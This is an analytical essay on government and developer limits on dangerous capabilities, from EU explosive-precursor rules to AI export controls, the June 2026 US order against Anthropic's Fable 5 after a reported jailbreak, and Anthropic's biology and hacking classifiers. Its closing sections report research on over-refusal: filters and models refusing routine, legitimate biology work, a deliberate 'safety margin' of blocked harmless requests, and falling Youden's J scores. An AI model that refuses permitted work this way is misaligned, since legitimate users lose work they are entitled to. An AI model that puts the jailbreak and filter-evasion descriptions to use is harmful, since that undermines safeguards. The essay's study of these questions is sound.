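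Businesses and other professional users can still buy stronger products. The seller must check the buyer's identity, trade and intended use, and report suspicious transactions, including attempted ones. Online marketplaces also have duties.

The European rule's concentration limits distinguish legitimate buyers from dangerous ones better than quantity limits do for pseudoephedrine. A weak solution meets most households' needs and is much less useful to a bomb-maker, so the rule can separate the two groups without recording every purchase. This isn't possible with cold medicine, because patients and drug producers need the same ingredient. The European rule is also more careful than the Texas permit was about whom it burdens, since a professional chemist can show what the product is for. Hobbyists who need a strong product and live in a country that doesn't issue licences lose the most.

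The exemption for professionals is a weakness, because a terrorist could pose as one or steal from one. Ending it would disrupt farms, factories and laboratories across the continent, so the law relies on sellers to notice buyers whose explanations don't make sense.

There is little evidence on the effects. An older regulation, in force from 2014, had similar limits but left more to individual countries. The Commission evaluated it before proposing the new one. According to the 2019 law, the older regulation helped to reduce the threat, but the controls needed strengthening. All five attacks on the Commission's list happened under the older rules, so those rules did not keep ingredients from every determined attacker. But nobody can count the people who gave up because a shop refused them, and such attacks are too rare for comparing yearly totals to show much.

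According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), the Commission must evaluate the newer law by 2 February 2026. By early December the Commission did not appear to have published its report.

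## Government restrictions on AI models

The European Union based its explosives rule on the concentration at which hydrogen peroxide becomes useful to a bomb-maker, but nobody has found an equivalent measure for AI. Governments have instead written rules about a single application, the amount of computation used in training, the file containing a finished model, or lists of named technologies. In June 2026 the United States restricted two models by name.

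### Software for analysing satellite images

In January 2020 the US export office restricted one application of AI, the search for objects in pictures taken from above. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI system that is good at recognising images. A program came under the rule only if it did all of these things:

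- let a user mark objects such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what the network should find and what it should ignore
- adjusted the positive examples to a common scale, colour and rotation
- trained the network on the examples
- used the trained network to find the object in new pictures by matching its rotational pattern

Sales to every country except Canada required a licence, unless a US government agency was sending or receiving the software.

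An American company would have needed a licence to sell such a program to, for example, a Kenyan charity that counts flooded houses, because the program could be trained just as easily to find missile launchers. The rule would not have applied if the program did not adjust the examples. The company could probably also have sold the charity a finished house detector without a licence, since the rule described software for training a network. The definition excluded nearly all other AI, and the bureau did not expect many more licence applications. But a definition this detailed is easy to avoid, because a foreign army could buy or write a program that worked slightly differently.

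The control was temporary. The bureau put the software in the 0Y521 series, a holding category where an item stays for one year unless officials extend the period or move the item to a permanent entry. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls Extended for Geospatial Imagery Software* explains that the bureau can grant two one-year extensions if the government proposes the same control to its international partners, and can go beyond that only if it finds a national security or foreign policy need. The bureau used both extensions, the second through its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). Its table, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, lists 6 January 2023 as the date the software drops off the control list, and a June 2026 copy shows no later extension, so the control appears to have lapsed on that date. By contrast, the 40-bit limit on encryption keys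 had no expiry date and lasted until officials agreed to change it.

### Training compute in Europe and California

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use it as a proxy for danger because developers know the figure before they release a model, and more compute tends to produce a more capable model.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Developers of models above that threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those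 with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan and follow it.

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a word or part of a word in the training text). Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Its developer would have the extra duties in Europe but none in California. A model of the same size would reach the California threshold at about 42 trillion tokens.

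The same amount of compute can produce a model that is good at hacking or mediocre at it. A much smaller model trained on virus genomes might be more dangerous in one respect and still fall far below both thresholds. The EU law allows for some of these mismatches between compute and danger. A developer can argue that its large model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate smaller models or change the threshold.

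The thresholds cover models that people use for homework, accounting and many other tasks, but the duties fall on a small number of developers, who do not need permission to release a model. A hospital that uses a covered model has no duties under the thresholds, and a company that makes minor changes to one usually has none either. Covering a harmless model therefore mostly means extra paperwork for its developer, much as factories have to report to chemical weapons inspectors. The EU duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining these developers.

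### Exporting a model's weights

A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to GAO. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Faegre Drinker, 2025), and only to *closed-weight* models, whose developers keep the weights private.

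An American company with such a model could let customers in Brazil send it questions over the internet, because only the answers would leave the United States. Copying the weights to a data centre in São Paulo to serve those customers faster would have counted as an export. If the company had published the weights for anyone to download, the control would not have applied. This exemption protected research that depends on published models, but it also left open the easiest way for a foreign government to get one. The bureau also warned American cloud companies to be careful when they trained a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm and then handed over the weights.

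No company ever had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The control on weights stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule mainly covers hardware, and requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

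### China's list of technologies

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies to add to the country's export controls, 23 of them in AI. Of the 40, the draft would prohibit the export of 14 and require permission to export the other 26. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited AI items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or essential information systems.

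The exemptions matter more to ordinary users. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers models containing restricted technology when they are deployed abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

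A Malaysian bank could therefore keep sending questions to a model that runs in China. Before installing a private copy on the bank's own computers, which would keep customer records in Malaysia, the Chinese developer would have to check whether the model contained anything on the list. The bank's purpose would be the same in both cases, and the private copy would better protect its customers' privacy. But the developer could not take back the copy the way it can switch off an account.

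Chinese officials told China Daily, in *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), that they wanted to protect national security and core technologies. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Protecting core technologies is partly a commercial aim, so a broad list may serve its purpose even where it covers harmless technologies. The ministries did not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Even so, exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

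### The US order of 12 June 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are two versions of one model from the American company Anthropic. The model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to organisations it had vetted, through a trusted access programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public on 9 June 2026 with safety classifiers that block hacking requests.

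Two days later Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the Trump administration that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on a call with White House officials arranged to discuss another matter. On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company had 90 minutes and no details of the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

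Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. It required Anthropic, effective immediately, to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, and users had lost access by about 10 pm. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

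The restriction on foreigners affected Americans only because Anthropic had no technical way to separate the two groups, so the restriction became a worldwide shutdown. Similarly, many software companies in the 1990s sold Americans the weak encryption they had made for export.

The suspension also affected businesses that used the models indirectly, through other software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows that called the models without anyone noticing, and to check which foreign employees could reach the models indirectly. Many businesses could switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, but the law firm warned that switching might require new testing or break a promise to a customer. There appears to be no estimate of the total loss. Fable 5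 had been on sale for only four days, so few companies can have come to depend on it. Most users had to use another model for less than three weeks, but the security organisations that lost Mythos 5 had no close substitute.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it. A senior official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to Politico, as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Officials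 also told Fox Business that the company's response had destroyed their trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the restrictions. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said nobody in the government had raised this suspicion during the talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that officials had approved 111 organisations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China.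 The National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out.

Together, these reasons make a serious case. Anthropic itself had described the hacking skills of its Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, and had said that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak. If a hostile intelligence service had got full use of the model, it could have attacked thousands of systems before their owners repaired them, and a pause of a few weeks would have done little harm by comparison.

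In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected mainly that the reported jailbreak had produced only minor results, which other public models could produce without a jailbreak. The company argued that if the government withdrew every model with a flaw this narrow, no leading developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

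Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that they found the same software flaws. If so, Chinese intelligence would have gained nothing from this jailbreak. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking for the restrictions to be lifted.

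The evidence about who had access to Mythos is stronger than the evidence about the jailbreak, and the order was poorly targeted at both problems. Foreign nationality is a very poor way to identify military intelligence officers. The order covered Canadian accountants and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 if the company had found a way to check users' nationality. To address the concern about Mythos 5, the government could have asked Anthropic to cut off particular organisations. According to a source close to the company, officials had made one such request a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic had quickly complied.

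### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and Reuters reported that the department had never used it before. The other lets the bureau tell a company privately that it needs a licence because goods might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using the second power to cover every foreign person worldwide.

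Lawyers also doubted that Anthropic had exported anything. The "deemed export" rule applies only if a foreigner receives the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable user receives only answers to questions, not the weights or source code. The bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.

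The government's best reply is that access to a model is a slow way of exporting it if enough answers can reproduce much of it. In a process called *distillation*, someone asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay considers the government's argument weak because the rules already exclude ready-to-run programs from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct their source code.

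Comparing the order with the rule on weights and the Chinese draft shows how unusual it was to restrict access.

| How a foreign customer gets the model | US weights rule, January 2025 | China's draft, October 2026 | US order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends questions over the internet | No licence | Not covered | Licence |
| Receives a private copy | Licence for the largest closed models | Covered if it contains listed technology | Licence |
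| Downloads weights already published | Exempt | Exempt | Does not arise, as Anthropic keeps the weights private |

No court settled the question, so the government can use the same argument again. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

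### The return of the models

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed restricted. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because officials could decide who used it. Small firms and foreign security teams not on the list had to wait.

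Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world the next day. He said the bureau had reassessed the risk of diversion. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) noted that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. The company admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocked a request, Anthropic told the user and passed the request to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so programmers still got an answer.

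The new filter kept producing false positives after the order ended, and it was added to filters that Anthropic had already made stricter than in any earlier release. Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives but did not say how many there were, so outsiders cannot weigh them against the filter's benefit. If the weaker models could produce the same results, blocking them in Fable 5 had little benefit. The filter may still have been worth accepting as a condition of getting the model back.

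### A voluntary process after the order

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process in which developers can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on trusted partners for early access. The June episode made that process look less voluntary. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order against Anthropic, and said the law didn't require them to.

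Members of both parties questioned this approach. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that private letters to single companies were replacing public rules that apply to everyone. Rep. Liccardo's office had already asked Lutnick in June what the decision meant for other developers (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A developer that doesn't know what will trigger a letter has reason to hold back a model, or to filter it more heavily than the government would demand. Kessler replied to his critics that more regulation did not necessarily produce more security.

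Two proposals could make the line clearer. Mayer Brown suggested that the bureau identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in the 0Y521 series, which once included the satellite imagery rule. Developers would then know what the control covered, and it would expire unless officials renewed it. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the June jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. The scores would not settle who decides whether a model should come off the market.

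### Banning a capability, limiting models or punishing misuse

Some people think governments can ban the dangerous abilities of AI and leave the rest alone. The physicist Anthony Aguirre argued in his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence. He argued that most of the benefits people want, such as new medicines, could come from tools that lack at least one of the three. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which he helped to found, similarly called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is wide scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for building it.

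This restriction is hard to enforce because nobody can inspect a model for the combination Aguirre describes before the model exists. He therefore proposed a legal cap on compute, including a limit of 10²⁷ operations for a training run. The cap would have the same problems as the European and Californian thresholds but a much heavier penalty, because a developer that exceeded it by mistake would lose the model instead of having to file paperwork. As training methods improve, the cap would also have to fall to keep out the same abilities, and it would then exclude a larger number of ordinary models.

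Trump administration officials took a similar but narrower view in June. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set. On that view, a government can restrict one or two models and leave hundreds alone. But that level will not stay exceptional for long if competitors keep improving.

Moussouris doubts that anyone can separate the dangerous ability from the useful one, at least in computer security. Defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it, so a model that can't find flaws is of little use to them. "All AI models need to be able to help defenders in exactly this way," she told Axios. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that a model nobody could misuse would have to be much less useful, because a model usually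 can't see the context that makes a request harmful. They add that keeping powerful AI in a few hands leaves everyone else less able to defend themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that limits on models are limits on AI in general, but they want governments to stop the race to build more powerful systems and accept the lost benefits. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers cannot predict which abilities a larger model will have, and that a sufficiently capable one would kill everybody. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about the size of the danger. If it is as great as they believe, preventing it would justify even very large spillover.

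The June case supports Moussouris's point about hacking. When Anthropic closed one gap in its safeguards, it also blocked ordinary debugging more often, as one would expect if the two kinds of work use the same skill. But people who used Fable 5 to draft contracts or translate letters had no reason to notice the new filter, whereas the export order had taken the whole model away from them. A limit on one ability inside a model can be far narrower than a limit on the model, even if it always has some drawbacks.

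Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, has urged Congress to punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies develop models. The firm would profit from that policy, but its argument has merit because breaking into a computer is already a crime, and enforcing that law does not burden legitimate users. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that governments should focus on making computer systems harder to attack. He said that criminals ignore export rules and that he had just used a less powerful Claude model to stage a ransomware attack in a demonstration.

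Punishment works best against people the police can find, and an American prosecutor has little hold over a foreign intelligence officer, the kind of user Lutnick's letter was about. Better defences work against everyone, but they take time to build. Project Glasswing was meant to provide that time by letting defenders use Mythos before attackers had anything like it. The benefit depended on whom Anthropic and the government admitted, and Herrera and Nolan report that foreign governments and companies were clamouring to get in.

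## Filters that block biology and hacking requests to AI models

AI developers usually try to restrict their models more narrowly than the export order of June 2026 did. They keep the model available and block requests on the few subjects that worry them most, mainly biological weapons and hacking. They do this largely with safety classifiers, which are separate from the model and can stop a request before the model starts on it.

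### What happens to a blocked request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains how the screening works on Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1:

1. The user sends a message. Classifiers check it together with everything else the model will read, including uploaded files, search results and saved notes from earlier conversations.
2. If no classifier flags anything, Fable answers. A classifier can still interrupt the answer partway through.
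3. If a classifier does flag something, the system runs the same request on a less capable model from Anthropic's Opus series. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*.
4. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.
5. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back.

The classifiers also scan files, so a user can be switched from Fable to Opus without typing anything risky. This might happen to a lawyer who uploads a 300-page court record in which a few pages discuss a poison. Switching back to Fable may not help, because the flagged pages are still part of the conversation.

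Companies that build software on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops. This matters most for automated work with many steps. If a filter had a 5% chance of blocking each step of a ten-step analysis, independently of the others, about 60% of the analyses would finish.

Anthropic charges for biology requests that the filter blocks before Fable writes anything, but not for hacking requests blocked at the same point. It says that the charge disrupts coordinated attacks on the filters and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives, but it does not give the false positive rates. A scientist whose harmless question triggers the biology filter therefore pays for the refusal and again for the answer from Opus.

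### The safety margin

Anthropic's staff build a classifier by writing rules for what it should block and allow, producing training examples from the rules, and training the classifier on those examples. The hard part is telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because they can look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. People who make live vaccines have to grow the germ the vaccine protects against.

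Anthropic wants its filters to block both clearly harmful requests and dual-use ones. It also deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls these the *safety margin*.

Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score out of 100, and users send 100 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones. Blocking scores above 80 stops 90 of the harmful requests and 200 of the harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 40 stops 99 harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. With this margin, the filter blocks nine more harmful requests and 4,800 more harmless ones, or about 530 harmless requests for each additional harmful one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the nine could do. The fallback reduces the burden on the people who sent the harmless requests, because they still get an answer, though a slightly worse one.

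The margin is also meant to protect against tricks for getting round the filter. Anthropic argues that most of these tricks work only slightly, so a person who succeeds will usually reach material in the margin, which was probably harmless.

Anthropic, however, applies the term "false positive" to the harmless requests in the margin, which leaves out some of the legitimate work that the filter blocks. When the filter blocks a toxicologist who is working on an antidote, she loses access to the better model even though her work is legitimate. This doesn't count as a false positive because her request is dual-use, and the filter was designed to block such requests.

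### Fable 5 and biology

Before Fable 5, Anthropic used its classifiers to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It went further in June 2026, saying that it was worried well-resourced groups would seek help with very risky research and that its models had become much better at practical science. In one test, the models predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic hadn't trained them for this task, but they did better than AI systems built specifically to work on proteins. The same ability might help someone design a dangerous virus.

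Fable 5 therefore launched with filters that blocked almost all biology requests. A patient asking what a blood test meant, or a student revising for a biology exam, would usually get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

On 7 August Anthropic announced a more precise filter. It had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and could give doctors and nurses more support. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5. The company acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

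Anthropic has described the 85% cut in two ways. In August, it said the cut applied to all biology-related fallbacks. If so, and if the new filter released only harmless requests, at least 85% of the fallbacks in the tests had been harmless by the company's own standards. But *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next version, applies the figure only to harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. In that case, total biology-related fallbacks fell by less than 85%. Either way, a professional virologist may have noticed no difference.

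Anthropic has since extended the restriction to a cheaper model, Opus 5.5. Opus 5 has no Fable-style biology filter, but Opus 5.5 does because it is better at biology, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Like Fable, it hands dual-use questions to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6% on a test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. A filter tied to ability will probably cover more of a company's products with each generation. Meanwhile, biologists without special access stay on Opus 5 as other users get better models.

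### Fable 5 and hacking

The hacking filter started out just as cautious. It blocked clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, but also ambiguous ones, such as one to look for vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic tightened the filter further to end the June shutdown.

Fable 5.1 now lets users ask it to find vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them. Requests to do penetration testing, or to search for flaws in a finished program without its source code, still go to an Opus model. Anthropic expected the hacking filter to interrupt users of Claude Code, its programming tool, around 60% fewer times per session.

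| Request | Fable 5 at launch | Fable 5 after the August update | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient asks what a blood test means | Usually Opus | Fable | Fable |
| A drug company asks for help designing a molecule | Opus | Opus | Opus, unless vetted for Mythos 5.1 |
| A programmer asks for vulnerabilities in her own code | Usually Opus | Usually Opus | Fable |
| A penetration tester asks for a working exploit | Opus | Opus | Opus |

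Anthropic also said the change cut false positives by 60%, but it conceded that part of the reduction came from allowing something it had previously forbidden. A developer can always reduce false positives this way without making its classifier more accurate. In this case the new rule was sensible, and it partly met Moussouris's objection.

Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards, so the gap between their scores is a rough measure of how much the filters still reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On a test of scientific research with a computer, the gap between the 5.2 versions was only 0.7 percentage points, well within the margin of error Anthropic gave for an earlier run of the test. These averages are weak evidence of how the filters affect work in the restricted fields. For protein design, Anthropic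 published a score for Mythos 5.2 but not for Fable 5.2.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* confirms that the current version of Fable still passes many biology and hacking questions to weaker models, normally Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for hacking.

### The share of requests affected

Two very different figures have circulated for the share of traffic affected by Fable 5's restrictions: about 0.03% and up to 5%.

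Anthropic also limits Fable's help with building the most advanced AI models, such as designing the specialised chips that train them. Fortune (2026) reported the company's estimate that this limit, which is separate from those on biology and hacking, would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic.

The larger figure comes from Anthropic's launch announcement, where the company reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. It covers biology, chemistry, hacking and attempts to copy the model, so it is the better guide to the overall effect at launch. But it counts sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If every session had 20 requests and one session in 20 had a single fallback, the filters would have blocked 0.25% of requests. The share of requests blocked was probably well below 5%, although Anthropic did not publish it. The session figure also came from early data,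 before the company tightened one filter and loosened the other.

An average over all users also doesn't show how unevenly the filter affected different users. If 3% of sessions were about biology and the filter interrupted all of them, Anthropic could still truthfully report that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

The limit on AI development raised a different problem, because at first Fable showed users no notice when the limit applied. A user who got a poor answer couldn't know whether the model had failed or a safeguard had limited its answer, and nobody outside the company could have counted how often the safeguard was applied by mistake. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune that it would make the limit visible.

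### The case for launching with a broad filter

Anthropic could have held Fable 5 until it had a more precise biology filter, which it estimates would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It launched with a crude filter instead, so programmers, accountants and translators got the model in June, while biologists kept the Opus models they already had.

This argument is good but limited. The refined filter arrived about two months after the launch, so the estimate of the delay appears to have been made in good faith. Launching with the broad filter left almost nobody worse off than waiting would have, because biologists would have been using Opus in July either way.

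A narrower filter in June would have been better for biologists, but Anthropic considered it too dangerous. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Outsiders can do little to check this. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices carry out laboratory procedures relevant to virology. The trial found no statistically significant benefit overall, but so few people in either group completed the work that a real benefit would have been hard to detect. Fable 5 is also far more capable than those models, so the trial is weak evidence against Anthropic's judgement.

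The argument from delay gets weaker as the months pass. Professional biologists were still waiting for general access to Fable when version 5.2 came out. A company that is selling a model to everyone else has less commercial reason to hurry than one that can't sell its product at all until the filter improves. But Anthropic narrowed both filters within months, and it would like to have drug companies as customers.

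### Routine tasks and concealed hazards

Outside researchers have measured how well such filters separate legitimate biology from dangerous biology, though not yet on Fable 5. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, wrote 107 tasks for AI agents. They adapted 61 "routine" tasks from published research and invented another 46 that looked like ordinary research but contained a hazard that became clear only after some analysis of the attached data. One routine task was to come up with small proteins that would attach to a cobra toxin, which is similar to work on antivenoms.

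The researchers tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with software that lets it open files and use tools, and ran each one three times on every task. The configurations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Anthropic's Opus models refused the most tasks of both kinds.

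Of the 16 configurations, the ones that refused more hazardous requests almost always refused more legitimate research requests too, and the correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.91. Moving the threshold on the National Research Council's imaginary lie detector produced the same pattern. If some developers had much more accurate filters than others, the correlation should have been weaker.

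Most of the refusals came from the developer's filter, not the model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly react to words such as "pathogen", whatever the work involves.

The design of the test exaggerates the problem. The researchers filled the routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and kept it out of the hazardous ones, so a filter that relies mainly on wording was bound to do badly. The results are little guide to how the same filters handle an open request for help with a weapon. The researchers also point out that not all the routine tasks are perfectly safe. They set out to measure how strict each system is, and leave developers to decide the right level.

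They also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out, hoping that a model that could examine the data would spot what a filter had missed. GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks this way, compared with 13% when they were given the tasks to carry out. But GPT-5.5's own refusals of routine, legitimate tasks also rose, to 20%. These figures come from a small sample because the filters blocked so many tasks before the models could consider them. They are weak evidence that reasoning will solve the problem, although models have improved since.

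### Youden's J

A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses only risky requests or harmless ones too. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with matched sets of three questions that ask for the same protein-design work and differ mainly in the target. In one set, the user wants a protein that attaches to a human protein (classed as benign), to a protein from tuberculosis bacteria (borderline), or to a bacterial toxin on the US select agent list (dual-use). If a model refuses the toxin question but answers the one about the human protein, it must be reacting to the target, because the task is the same.

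In May 2026, researchers put 141 such questions to 19 models, five times each. The models' outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The test also included 15 questions that every model should refuse, but three models failed to refuse them.

To compare the models, the researchers used a statistic called Youden's J:

J = share of risky questions refused − share of harmless questions refused

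A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and a perfect model would score 1. Suppose model A refuses 90 of 100 risky questions and 85 of 100 harmless ones, while model B refuses 60 of the risky ones and 5 of the harmless ones.

| | Risky questions refused | Harmless questions refused | Overall refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 85% | 87.5% | 0.05 |
| Model B | 60% | 5% | 32.5% | 0.55 |

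Model A hardly distinguishes between the two kinds of question, though its refusal rate makes it look safer. In the real results, Grok 4.20 similarly had the highest J, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh for refusals. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions did and was no better at detecting dual-use questions, so it had evidently become stricter mainly with harmless ones.

The Claude refusals also looked automatic. Of those that Weidener and colleagues counted as outright refusals, 99.8% gave the same type of reason. When the researchers reworded the general instructions for a smaller set of questions, refusal rates for the two Claude models tested changed by at most 6.7 percentage points. Both findings are more consistent with a separate filter blocking the requests than with the model assessing each one.

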